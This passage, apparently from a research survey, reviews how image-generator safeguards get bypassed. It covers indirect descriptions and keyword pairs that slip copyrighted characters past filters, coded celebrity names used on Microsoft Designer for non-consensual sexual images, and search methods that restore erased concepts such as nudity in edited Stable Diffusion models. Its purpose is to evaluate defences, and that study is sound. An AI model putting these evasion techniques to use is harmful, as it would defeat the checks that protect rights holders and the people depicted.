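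The figures for restricted content are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues searched the gallery for violent, pornographic, disturbing and hateful prompts, removed any that contained a word on an existing blocklist, and counted a picture as unsafe if either of two classifiers flagged it. They did not run the removed prompts for comparison, so it is unclear how much difference the missing words made. Some of the remaining prompts ask openly for horror pictures but happen to contain no listed word. The paper's introduction also describes Midjourney as safer than the DALL-E models, although Midjourney had a higher share of flagged pictures than either.

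In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared prompts that named a copyrighted character with prompts that described the character without the name. They tested 50 characters, including Mickey Mouse and Pikachu, mainly on Playground v2.5, an open image generator. About 60% of the characters appeared when the prompt gave the name, and about 48% appeared when it gave a 60-word description instead.

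The researchers had GPT-4 write 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by how close their embeddings were to the embedding of the character's name. The closest descriptions produced 24 of the 50 characters (48%), and the most distant produced 16. The 48% figure therefore seems to apply to a well-chosen description, and an average one would do somewhat worse. The researchers used GPT-4V to check whether each picture showed a copyrighted character. On a sample of 200 pictures, its answers matched the majority view of six of the researchers 82.5% of the time.

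Coded wording produced the characters far less often than description did. When He and colleagues replaced one random letter in each name, Playground generated only 8 of the 50 characters, and with three letters replaced, only one. A misspelled name may get past a word list, but Playground usually could not interpret it. A product that first uses a language model to interpret the prompt might well correct the spelling, so this result may not hold for such products.

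DALL-E 3's filter rejected requests that named a character, but the model still drew several of these characters from 60-word descriptions. He et al. show examples but do not give a success rate.

### Why two ordinary words can be enough

A 60-word description gives the model a lot of information, but a study by He and colleagues found that much less can also work. In one case, two generic keywords consistently made the model draw Nintendo's Mario.

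An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 10,000 captions in a model's training data contain the word "Paris" and that 15% of their pictures show the Eiffel Tower. Another 5,000 captions contain "iron", and 6% of their pictures show the tower. Either word alone is only weak evidence that a picture shows the tower. But suppose 300 captions contain both words, and 285 of their pictures show it. A model trained on these captions will treat the two words together as a request for the tower, because captions containing both almost always came with a picture of it.

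He and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing keywords in several ways. They started with 50 candidate words for each character and ranked them by how often they appeared with its name in various collections of text. They also tried ranking them by embedding similarity, or using the words a language model rated most relevant. The most effective keywords were usually those that often appeared with the name in the captions of LAION, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web. Many image generators were trained on LAION, so this supports the idea that the models learned the associations from captions.

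Five LAION keywords produced nearly as many characters as a 60-word description, and 20 keywords produced more than the description did. In another test, a list of 50 keywords produced 29.7 characters on average, compared with 30.3 for the character's name.

A word list can't easily stop these requests, because it would be absurd to block ordinary words like "Paris" or "iron" on their own. Blocking pairs of words would be reasonable, but 50 candidate words form 1,225 pairs, and someone would have to test which ones work for each character and each model. A user who asks for a generic figure may also get its most famous example, a copyrighted character they didn't want, and the company then has an infringing picture.

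### Rewriting the prompt and steering away from the character

When someone asked DALL-E 3 for a picture through ChatGPT, a language model first rewrote the request to comply with OpenAI's policies. He et al. imitated this step by giving GPT-4 instructions that people had extracted from the product, adapted to stress copyright. They then combined the rewriting with negative prompts, which steer the picture away from listed words. The table shows how many of the 50 characters still appeared in Playground's pictures, averaged over three runs.

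| Negative prompt | Original prompt with the name | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and two sets of five keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting prompts alone kept about half the characters out of the generated images. In the paper's example, the rewritten prompt no longer named Mario but still listed his clothes and most recognisable features, so a direct request had become an indirect one. These indirect descriptions may explain the failures, since rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more of the top five LAION keywords than those that did not (0.67 on average, against 0.39).

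Combining both methods worked much better, and the pictures still matched the general type of figure the user asked for. On Stable Diffusion XL, the number of characters fell from 33 to 1.7, but on the video generator VideoFusion it fell only from 28.3 to 11.3.

Negative prompts also helped when the user described a character without naming it. Using the character's name as a negative prompt reduced the number of characters that appeared from 21.0 to 10.3. This requires the system to know which name to use, which He and colleagues assumed it did. They tested this assumption separately by asking a language model whether each of 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and 200 ordinary prompts resembled a copyrighted character. It recognised 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts.

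A filter that detects characters from descriptions was therefore already possible in 2024. But the ordinary prompts came from an unrelated collection, so the test probably contained few hard cases, such as a request for a plumber who is not Mario. The low error rate would also matter more in everyday use, where most requests are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 requests described a copyrighted character, the detector would catch 94 of them and flag about 330 of the others. That would make it a poor basis for refusing requests but a much better one for adding a negative prompt, because wrongly flagged users would still get a picture.

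### Commercial systems in 2026

These experiments used models from 2022 to 2024. In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues ran a similar comparison on eleven commercial systems and three open models (*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, 2026). Their 1,809 prompts covered 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. The researchers work for Sony, which owns the rights to many characters and so has an interest in the question.

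Averaged over all 14 models, about 50% of the requests that included a name produced a recognisable character, person or logo. Without the name, 27 to 28% did, whether the requests used 30 words, 60 words or a list of keywords. The models refused only 7 to 8% of the unnamed requests. In most of the other failures, the detector recognised nothing in the picture, so poor descriptions or limited models caused more of these failures than the filters did.

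The descriptions, written by the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, were not especially good. One gave Wonder Woman golden hair, and some descriptions of celebrities listed only a build, a hair colour and a strong jaw, which would fit thousands of people. Celebrities appeared least often of any category. ImplicitBench had described celebrities by their works, which may be one reason its success rates were higher.

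Asking by name works better on systems with weak filters, but not on systems that block names. Runway's Gen-4 Image and Amazon's Nova Canvas and Titan Image G2 refused about 80% of named requests, and nearly all those they accepted were for logos, so requests that named a character or celebrity almost always failed. The same systems refused unnamed requests only a fifth to a half as often. Hoag and colleagues suggest that these systems combine a list of names with a classifier that checks the finished picture, though the companies do not publish the details.

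Titan Image G2 refused 29% of the 30-word descriptions and 42% of the 60-word ones. The extra detail seems to have helped the filter identify the target. In the model of the driver and the police officer, the longer hint came closer to the threshold at which an honest officer acts. The other systems' refusal rates rose only slightly.

Even the three strict systems refused only 1 to 2% of requests for logos, compared with roughly 30 to 70% in the other categories. DALL-E 3, by contrast, refused logos more often than anything else. A company's filter evidently covers the ideas that the company has thought of or worried about, so a user who wants something else may not need an indirect request.

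The absolute rates in this study are uncertain because the automatic detector made many mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.71 and an accuracy of 67.7%. These scores and the make-up of the test set imply that it flagged about 48% of the pictures that did not show the intended target. It may have flagged some of those correctly because they showed another character or brand. The same detector was used for all the prompts, so the comparison between named and unnamed requests is more reliable than either rate alone.

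### Descriptions and erased models

In all the tests so far, the generator could draw the target, and the safeguards had to stop it. Erasure is supposed to remove the generator's ability to draw it.

The team that developed Erased Stable Diffusion tried an early version of this test with the Eiffel Tower. They wrote five phrases that refer to the tower without naming it, including "a famous landmark of Paris", and erased each phrase from a separate copy of the model. When prompted with the tower's name, the original model drew it in 79 of 100 pictures, and the edited copies drew it in 38 on average.

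The results partly support the researchers' conclusion that their method responds to the meaning of the words. Erasing a phrase did affect pictures requested by another name, but nearly half of the towers still appeared. The test erased a description and then asked for the landmark by name, whereas in the usual case developers erase the name and a user supplies the description. The researchers also tested the usual case but reported only that the results were similar. They used ESD-x, and ESD-u might have done better on descriptions, as it later did on synonyms. They did not check whether the edited models could still draw Notre-Dame, which is also a famous landmark of Paris.

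Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested this much more systematically. Their benchmark, SEE, starts with 79 everyday objects in 11 broad classes, such as "car" and "bicycle" in the class "vehicle". Each prompt names an object and may add a size, a colour and a material. Each of these attributes has three possible values or can be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. The prompts range from "car" to "small red wooden car".

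The researchers erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods: Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM (which adds a small adapter to the model) and AdvUnlearn (which trains the model against adversarial inputs). They made four pictures for every prompt. Erasing a concept should also remove all its variants, so erasing "car" should remove red cars, and erasing "vehicle" should remove cars of every kind. The table shows how often an image classifier still found the erased concept.

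| Method | Variants of the erased concept | Concepts to keep | Vehicles after erasing "vehicle" | Food after erasing "food" | Kitchen items after erasing "kitchen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.7% | 92.2% | 95.7% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 63.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 95.4% | 93.8% | 62.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 91.6% | 88.0% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 94.8% | 87.9% | 65.7% |
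| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 94.0% | 90.1% | 66.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 93.2% | 89.7% | 64.9% |

Erasing "vehicle" had almost no effect on requests for particular vehicles. For seven of the 11 classes, the broader concept still appeared more than 80% of the time with every method. (The paper gives the number of such classes as both six and eight, but its table shows seven.) The original model's scores for the 11 classes were between 86% and 97%, so erasure changed little or nothing in several of them.

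The methods did better in the first column of the table, where the concept survived in 23 to 34% of pictures. These averages presumably come mainly from objects such as "car", whose variants repeat the erased word. As the weight-editing calculation predicts, the concept survived more often when the prompt's embedding was further from that of the erased prompt, or when the prompt had more added adjectives.

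### What happened to the concepts to keep

The second column is arguably more worrying. Before erasure, the model drew the requested concept 92% of the time. After erasure, it drew only 53 to 67% of the concepts that the developers wanted to keep. The concepts closest to the erased one were affected most. For example, every method of erasing "blue couch" also left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

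This loss is far larger than the inventors of the methods had found. In the MACE paper's comparison, MACE and UCE hardly affected the other classes. But that comparison used only ten simple classes, while SEE includes many more concepts closely related to the erased one. This seems very unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the concepts to keep in SEE also include unrelated ones. The implementations or settings may also have differed.

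Erasure also sometimes moved an adjective to the wrong object. Saha and colleagues asked for a target with some attribute and a second object, such as a wooden bench and a bird. The attribute appeared on the second object in 35% of pictures before erasure and in 52 to 61% after. In one case the bench disappeared and the model drew a wooden bird.

False positives are easy to overlook in a model that has had a concept erased, because it may respond to a harmless request with a worse picture, whereas a user can see that something went wrong when a filter blocks the request.

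### Evasion or an incomplete instruction

When a model still generates cars after developers have erased "vehicle", Saha and colleagues describe this as evasion of the erasure. That seems too strong, because a person who types "car" is asking plainly for a car and may not know that "vehicle" was erased. The request is indirect only in relation to the word the developers chose to erase.

The developers also specified the concept only with the word "vehicle". People seldom caption a photograph of a bicycle with "vehicle", so the model may never have connected the two strongly. If so, the methods did roughly what the developers specified, but the specification was wrong.

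The Eiffel Tower test supports this interpretation. "A famous landmark of Paris" is also a broad phrase, but erasing it removed about half of the towers, probably because the model usually produces similar pictures for that phrase and many different ones for "vehicle". If so, erasing a broad term would protect against a specific request only when both produce much the same picture.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the instruction was incomplete, the developers can add "car", "bus" and "bicycle" to it, since the list of common vehicles is finite and users cannot easily invent new ones. If the problem is evasion, adding words helps much less, because anyone can describe the same tower in another way. Broad concepts such as violence fall in between, because developers can list gunfights and riots but would have trouble completing the list.

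Researchers could separate the two cases by erasing "vehicle" together with all its listed subclasses and then asking for vehicles by description only. Any vehicles that still appeared would be genuine evasions of the erasure. Saha and colleagues ran a related test on couches and teddy bears, erasing the 63 variants with adjectives as well as the plain name. When they erased everything at once, the edited models still generated the target. Erasing the variants one after another worked better, although RECE and MACE still produced objects that looked like couches.

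SEE does include failures that an incomplete instruction cannot explain. After the researchers erased "bird", the model no longer drew a bird when asked for one, but with every method it still drew a red bird when asked for a red bird, even though that prompt contained the erased word. This is stronger evidence against the methods than the car results, and it suggests that they changed the model's response to a short prompt without removing its ability to draw birds.

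The scores for the four lowest-scoring classes (kitchen items, accessories, electronics and indoor objects) are also ambiguous. Erasing "kitchen" reduced recognition of kitchen items by about a third. Forks, for example, may have disappeared from the images, or they may have appeared without a kitchen around them, so the classifier no longer chose "kitchen" as the label.

### Microsoft Designer

Products have faced the same problem with determined users. In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, made without her consent, spread widely on X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel whose members were using Designer, Microsoft's image generator. DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes* adds that Microsoft investigated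 but could not confirm that the images on X came from Designer.

In a later article, 404 Media reported that users had got past Designer's blocked terms by coding the name and asking for the sexual content indirectly. Designer ran on DALL-E 3, according to VentureBeat. When He and colleagues tested that model with cartoon characters, they found the same weakness. It is more surprising that the coded names worked, because misspellings had not worked on Playground. Perhaps the language model that prepares prompts for DALL-E 3 recognised the name and passed on enough information to draw the person, though no report establishes this.

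Microsoft responded by adding protections, including stronger filtering of text prompts (SiliconANGLE, 2024). B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a user complaining that requests for several celebrities now produced only generic women of a similar appearance. Complaints from people who had been abusing the product are fairly good evidence that it became harder to abuse, though some users may still have found wordings that worked.

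Two months later, the Microsoft engineer Shane Jones wrote to US regulators and others about the company's image generator, by then called Copilot Designer. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports Jones's view that the generator produced offensive and harmful images too easily. Jones had tested it in his spare time and obtained violent and sexual images, as well as pictures that appeared to infringe copyright. Microsoft then blocked some requests, but The Decoder (2024) reported that the generator still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Microsoft told CNBC that it continuously monitors and adjusts its safety filters.

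The quickest fix for a company is to block the requests that a critic has publicised. This does not change what the generator can produce, so users can still get the same picture by asking in another way that the filter does not recognise.

### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, at the end of September 2025. Copyright owners had to opt out to keep their characters out of its videos. Disney had done so, and Gizmodo reported that the app rejected requests for Darth Vader and Mickey Mouse. Harvard Law School's *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) notes that owners had to submit a request for each character or flag particular videos, and could not ask for blanket protection of their work.

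This arrangement resembles the list of subclasses that "vehicle" would need. The owner of a large catalogue has to think of every character in advance, and any left off the list stay available. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI* quotes a letter to OpenAI in which Disney said that copyright law does not require it to opt out.

Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised owners finer control over how users could depict their characters, including the option to block them completely. In *Sora update #1*, he compared this to the opt-in system the app already used for people's likenesses. Briefly's *OpenAI IP promises ring hollow to Sora losers* also quotes him conceding that some videos might "get through that shouldn't". TheWrap reported that characters from *Rick and Morty* appeared on the app despite the restrictions and that their owner,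 Warner Bros. Discovery, had raised this with OpenAI.

Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries, told 404 Media that Sora rejected prompts that named Hitler, but that users had generated his likeness by describing his appearance. 404 Media compared Sora's failures to Designer's, but noted that OpenAI had not explained exactly how it moderated Sora.

The tighter rules then drew the opposite complaint. Eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that users were struggling to generate anything without an error message. Sora even refused some public-domain characters. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how common these refusals were, because users post mostly about requests that fail. But this sequence is what one would expect from the trade-off between missed targets and false positives. OpenAI had to tighten the filter quickly, and it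 seems to have blocked many harmless requests along with the infringing ones.

### Single attempts and determined users

News reports cannot show how often requests get past filters, because journalists hear about the pictures that go viral and not about the requests that filters blocked. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a prompt filter missed the request, an image check missed the result, or the company never tried to block the idea. Benchmarks handle these questions better because researchers choose the requests in advance, count every refusal and can give the same prompts to several systems.

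But benchmarks usually give each request only a few chances, whereas the people in the Telegram channel could try repeatedly, change their wording and share what worked. A small failure rate then becomes much larger. On OpenAI's hostile test prompts, the main ChatGPT Images 2.5 model showed an unsafe picture 1.09% of the time. If a user made 100 attempts, each with that chance of success and independent of the others, the probability of at least one unsafe picture would be

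$$1 - (1 - 0.0109)^{100} \approx 0.67.$$

Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that recognises an idea may stop every version of it, and a user who finds a gap can keep using it. The calculation still shows why a company can report a low failure rate and face a public incident in the same month.

Companies can also penalize users. Microsoft warned in a statement to 404 Media that repeated attempts to produce forbidden content could lead to loss of access. A benchmark that sends thousands of prompts through a developer's account does not normally measure the effect of this threat. Losing access is the counterpart of the bribing driver's arrest, which the earlier comparison left out. The threat gives users another reason to describe the target instead of naming it, because a description is easier to pass off as an innocent request.

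## Searches for inputs that restore an erased concept

The SEE benchmark exposed gaps in concept erasure with a fixed list of ordinary prompts, such as one for a red bird. A search program looks for gaps more systematically, by changing the input until the edited model draws the concept that its developers erased. Kim and Qi state the goal in a general form. Let $G$ be the edited model, $y$ the prompt or its embedding, $z$ the noise from which the picture starts, and $x$ a picture of the erased concept. The search tries to make

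$$\lVert G(z, y) - x \rVert$$

as small as possible, so that the model's output comes close to the picture.

Searches differ in what they change, and this determines who could use the result. Some adjust the embedding of a made-up word. The resulting embedding matches no real word, so nobody could type it, and finding it normally requires the weights of the edited model or a closely related one. Others change the text of the prompt. Finding that text may also require the weights, but anyone can then type it. A third approach keeps the prompt unchanged and starts the model from a partly formed picture, which requires control over how generation begins.

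### Learned embeddings

Textual inversion, a technique from 2022, lets people personalise an image generator without changing its weights. Given a few photographs of someone's cat, for example, a program learns an embedding that makes the model draw that cat. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) used the technique to search for embeddings that would restore erased concepts, and called this Concept Inversion.

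They tested seven erasure methods, including ESD, UCE, Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts. They assumed an attacker who had the edited model's weights, knew which method the developers had used, and could find example pictures with an image search. They also assumed the attacker could not change the weights, because anyone able to do that could retrain the model on pictures of the concept.

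The methods mostly suppressed the concept when the prompt used its name. A classifier recognised the erased object in 9.9% of pictures on average, compared with 77.9% for the original model. When a learned embedding replaced the name, the figure rose to 57.9%. Most of the 9.9% came from negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, which anyone able to run this search could switch off. For the other five methods, the average was 3.5% with the name and 50.0% with the embedding.

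Results varied widely between objects. With UCE, a learned embedding brought back the French horn in 99.4% of pictures, as often as the original model drew it, but the golf ball in only 18.6%. With Forget-Me-Not, which retrains the layers that process the prompt, a learned embedding almost never brought back three of the ten objects, though the retraining may have damaged those models more generally.

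The search also worked for people and for nudity. Recognition of two erased film stars rose from 8.2% to 67.1%. The average count of exposed body parts rose from 26 to 171, compared with 100 for the original model. This higher count does not mean that erasure made the model worse, because the researchers put the learned embedding in front of all 4,703 I2P prompts, and the original model had produced detectable nudity for only 382 of them.

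The search may have taught the model the concept again, through the embedding, rather than finding it there. Pham and colleagues tested this by training two small models on handwritten digits, one of which never saw a particular digit. Textual inversion worked significantly worse for the missing digit. It also worked worse on Stable Diffusion for things that were probably absent from its training data. These results leave open the possibility that an embedding can sometimes produce a concept the model lacks. For example, it might assemble an Eiffel Tower from the model's general ability to draw iron lattice, arches and Paris. But the experiments make it unlikely that the embedding alone accounts for such high rates of recovery.

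Pham and colleagues also took an embedding learned on a model from which Van Gogh's style had been erased and gave it to the original model, which then produced images in that style. They conclude that the erasure methods behave much like input filters, because the methods move a concept to a different embedding without removing it.

The simple version of UCE worked out earlier shows how this can happen. It in effect shifts each embedding according to its overlap with the erased name, and except in special cases this shift is reversible. Some other embedding must then produce exactly the keys and values that the erased name used to produce, and the rest of the model, which the edit did not change, will draw the concept as before. This embedding may not correspond to any text, since a typed prompt can reach only the embeddings that the text encoder produces. A learned embedding does not have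 this restriction.

### Text that a user could type

In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) restricted the search to text. Their program, UnlearnDiffAtk, needs the edited model's weights and a picture of the target. It adds a few tokens, usually a meaningless string of words and fragments, to an existing prompt. Each search took 26 to 39 minutes on average on one graphics card.

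For nudity, ESD failed on 20.4% of the original prompts and on 76.1% after the search. Its failures rose from 2% to 32% for Van Gogh's style and from 2% to 24% for a garbage truck. Learned embeddings usually produced larger increases, as one would expect, since this search has fewer options. UCE already failed on 62% of the unaltered Van Gogh prompts, so its 94% failure rate after the search is more evidence of a weak edit than of an effective search.

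As a control, the researchers also added random text to the nudity prompts, trying as many variations as the search had steps. ESD failed on 57.8% of the prompts. Random text achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that the search did, and it required no access to the weights, only repeated attempts and a view of the results. ESD's protection against nudity seems to have depended heavily on the particular prompt. The researchers ran this control on only one method and one concept, so the result may not hold for others.

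### Avoidance and destruction

A model that redraws an erased concept for some unusual input evidently kept the ability to draw it. Some erasure methods might leave that ability intact while others remove it, and a single kind of search could easily fail to tell them apart. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, therefore applied several independent tests, which they call probes, to the same edited models. (This Lu is not the developer of MACE.)

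Erasure could work in two ways. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit disrupts how the prompt guides the model towards a picture. When asked for the Eiffel Tower, the model draws something else, but it can still draw the tower if guided by something other than the usual words. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still guides the model towards the tower, but the model now treats pictures of it as very unlikely, so it draws something similar, perhaps a radio mast.

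If erasure only makes a model avoid a concept, the model should still draw it when given other inputs. The pictures it substitutes should also vary, since nothing leads it towards any particular one. If erasure removes the ability to draw the concept, no kind of input should restore it, and the model should substitute much the same thing each time. It should also draw similar subjects worse.

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: UCE, its successor RECE, the two versions of ESD, gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at drawing the concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO, by Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), repeatedly searches for embeddings that restore the concept, then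 erases it from the original model, taking those embeddings into account.

The 13 concepts were ten objects, such as a church, a golf ball and a tench, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The table covers only the objects and shows how often a classifier recognised the one requested. Lower numbers mean better erasure, except in the last column. In the "partly formed picture" test, the original model did the first fifth of the image generation and the edited model did the rest.

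| Method | Name | Learned embedding | Altered text | Added noise | Partly formed picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
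| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful on the usual test, which asks for the concept by name, but the other columns show differences between them. Learned embeddings raised recognition of the erased concept from 4% to 71% for UCE, but only from 0% to 6% for STEREO. STEREO's resistance came with worse performance on unrelated concepts, which it drew recognisably 53% of the time, compared with 75% for UCE. *SuMa* (2025) likewise found that STEREO resisted learned embeddings but reduced image quality.

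A badly damaged model would score well on every test of erasure because it draws everything badly, but the general damage from STEREO is too small to explain its result. STEREO's accuracy on unrelated concepts is about 70% of UCE's. If STEREO had only made the model worse at everything by that proportion, a learned embedding should still have restored the erased object about 50% of the time, but it did so only 6% of the time.

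The trade-off between resisting these searches and preserving unrelated concepts is also weaker than a comparison of UCE with STEREO suggests. The Task Vector method resisted learned embeddings as well as STEREO did and preserved more of the unrelated concepts. RECE allowed 58% recovery from learned embeddings but only 7% from altered text, with little loss of unrelated concepts. The 7% figure matters more to a company whose customers can only enter text. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes a later defence that kept recovery below 10% on two of the same probes and accuracy on unrelated concepts at 81%, so the loss may be avoidable.

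Lu and colleagues looked for the predicted difference in replacements by gradually strengthening each edit and tracking what the model generated in place of the erased concept. Gradient ascent and the Task Vector method tended to converge on one substitute, while the two versions of ESD produced more varied pictures, like those the model makes without a prompt. This fits the two accounts, although the researchers acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes give consistent substitutes too. The team includes developers of ESD and UCE, so it is harder to blame the poor results for those methods on a rival setting them up badly.

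The probe that adds noise uses an ordinary prompt but alters the image at each step, so the model can produce images it otherwise would not. Its results need more caution because the researchers generated 24 versions for every prompt and kept the one most similar to the target, which gives this probe many more chances than a single request has. Even so, it sometimes recovered concepts that the other probes missed. In one example, it recovered a church when neither a learned embedding nor altered text could.

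Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that noise gives an edited model a nonzero probability of drawing the erased concept. The proof assumes that traces of the concept remain in the model, which is the point in dispute. Even if the assumption is correct, the probability could be far too small to matter.

### Completing a partly formed picture

STEREO did worst on partly formed pictures. It finished the picture as the erased object 3.2% of the time when the original model had completed a tenth of the generation process, and 21.2% of the time when the original model had completed a fifth.

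The original model's starting pictures did not contain enough of the church for just any model to finish it. A model erased with gradient ascent received pictures from the same stage and completed only 3.2% of them, although it was about as good as STEREO at drawing unrelated concepts. STEREO's defences against embeddings therefore seem to have left some of its ability to draw the erased concept intact.

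In a related test, the researchers hid the middle of a picture and had each edited model fill it in. The Task Vector model, which had resisted learned embeddings well, produced a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The classifier's scores for this test are close to useless because they cover the whole picture, including the part that wasn't hidden. Similarity scores for the hidden area alone are more informative. They were 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector and 22.7 for STEREO.

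Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, converted a picture of the erased concept back into the noise from which the model would have generated it. Starting from that noise, with an empty prompt, models edited with ESD, UCE and Receler all reproduced the erased object more than 92% of the time. Receler's developers had trained it to resist adversarial prompts, but an empty prompt contains no adversarial text to resist.

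This result is easy to overrate because the starting noise carries much of the original picture, and whoever supplies it already has a picture of the erased concept. The test shows that the edited model can still turn such information into an image, which is a weaker ability than inventing one. The result matters more for editing services, whose users upload a picture to get an altered version of it.

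### Whether a user can reach these inputs

To conclude that erasure fails in practice, researchers must also show that a user could find such an input, submit it and receive the picture.

Finding a learned embedding usually requires the model's weights. Kim and Qi say that access to the part of the model that forms the picture is rare in practice. That is true for customers of a closed service, but people who download an open model have access to all of it. They seldom need to search, however, because the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 is public and they can also retrain an edited model. A search would be of practical use mainly when developers have released only the edited version and retraining takes more resources than searching. In most other cases, it is useful for measuring what the erasure left in the model.

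Weng and colleagues measured how much the attacker's access matters. They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and frogs, and used an object detector to count how often those objects reappeared in generated images. Before erasure, the model drew the named object 96.1% of the time.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Text found without access to the edited model | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
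| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |

Embeddings found without access to the edited model's weights were much less effective. Against Receler, they did no better than the concept's plain name. A variant of the test raised the rates to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE, but raised Receler's only slightly. Weng and colleagues call this condition "black-box", but it still assumes that the attacker can give the model an embedding, which a text box does not allow.

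The altered text is more worrying for a service because it worked better against ESD than the transferred embeddings did, and anyone could type it. One person with technical skill could run the search and post the result for others to use.

Inputs found by searching one model seem likely to work against other erasure methods, but less likely to work on a different base model. When Zhang and colleagues took text found against ESD and tried it on another erasure method, Forget-Me-Not, it produced nudity for 82% of the prompts on the same version of Stable Diffusion, but for only 39% and 49% on versions 2.0 and 2.1. Some of that success probably wasn't due to the text, since Forget-Me-Not was already weak and drew erased objects for 40 to 52% of unaltered prompts. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) also reports that prompts found by UnlearnDiffAtk transfer poorly between different base models. However,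 *GRACE* (2026) found that embeddings designed for transfer could restore concepts in several edited models.

A simple program can also recognise nonsense text and reject it, but this defence would not help against readable text. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Exploitable*, report that an automatic search using readable prompts restored nudity in 97.8% of cases on average across five erasure methods, with no access beyond submitting prompts and seeing the pictures. Such a prompt is hard to distinguish from an indirect request that somebody kept rewording until it worked.

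That result comes from edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the safety filters switched off. A commercial service would normally check the prompt and the finished picture, and a blocked picture would give the search much less information. The service could also limit the number of attempts. The experiment shows that a user could recover concepts erased by these five methods when there were no other safeguards. It doesn't measure how often a product with several safeguards would fail.

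Finding an input that restores an erased concept shows that the model can still draw it, but a failed search shows only that no such input was found with the access and effort used. Srivatsan and colleagues found that learned embeddings could still restore concepts erased by three methods, including RECE, whose developers had presented them as robust to adversarial prompts. Similarly, anyone who had stopped after the first two probes for the church, which was later recovered, would have concluded that it was gone.

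### Comparison with human codes

Codes invented by people and adversarial inputs found by search programs are both meant to get past a safeguard while still working on their target. A human code usually has to work on other people, so it must be learnable. Enough people must see it for the group to adopt it, which also gives moderators a chance to notice it. An adversarial input has to work on only one model, so it doesn't have to make sense to anyone, and whoever finds it can keep it secret.

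Coded words and token strings found by search also go out of use for different reasons. People can keep using "seggs" after a classifier is replaced as long as readers understand it, although the new classifier may recognize it too. A token string that restores a concept in one model may stop working when the company replaces the model, even if nobody ever discovered the string. Coded names typed into an image generator, like those that users reportedly tried on Microsoft Designer, resemble both, since people share them but a machine has to interpret them.

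| Input | Who or what must understand it | What it exploits | Access needed | How it spreads | What makes it stop working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded wording | The intended readers, or the generator | A filter that does not link the new form to the old word | A place to type | Imitation | The filter learns the code, or readers lose track of it |
| Dog whistle | The in-group | An innocent public meaning | Familiarity with the group's usage | Talk within the group | Outsiders learn the second meaning and judge the context |
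| Learned embedding | The edited model | Drawing ability that the edit left in the weights | Weights to find it, and a system that accepts embeddings | A small file shared among users of related models | A different base model, or erasure that removes the ability |
| Altered prompt text | The edited model | Embeddings that the edit did not cover | Weights or repeated attempts to find it, then only a text box | Copying the text | A new model, a gibberish filter if the text is nonsense, or broader erasure |
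| Partly formed picture | The edited model | Drawing ability that works without the prompt | Control over how generation starts | Sharing the file, or making a new one | A system that refuses such starting points, or a check on the finished picture |

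## Erasure methods built to withstand rewording

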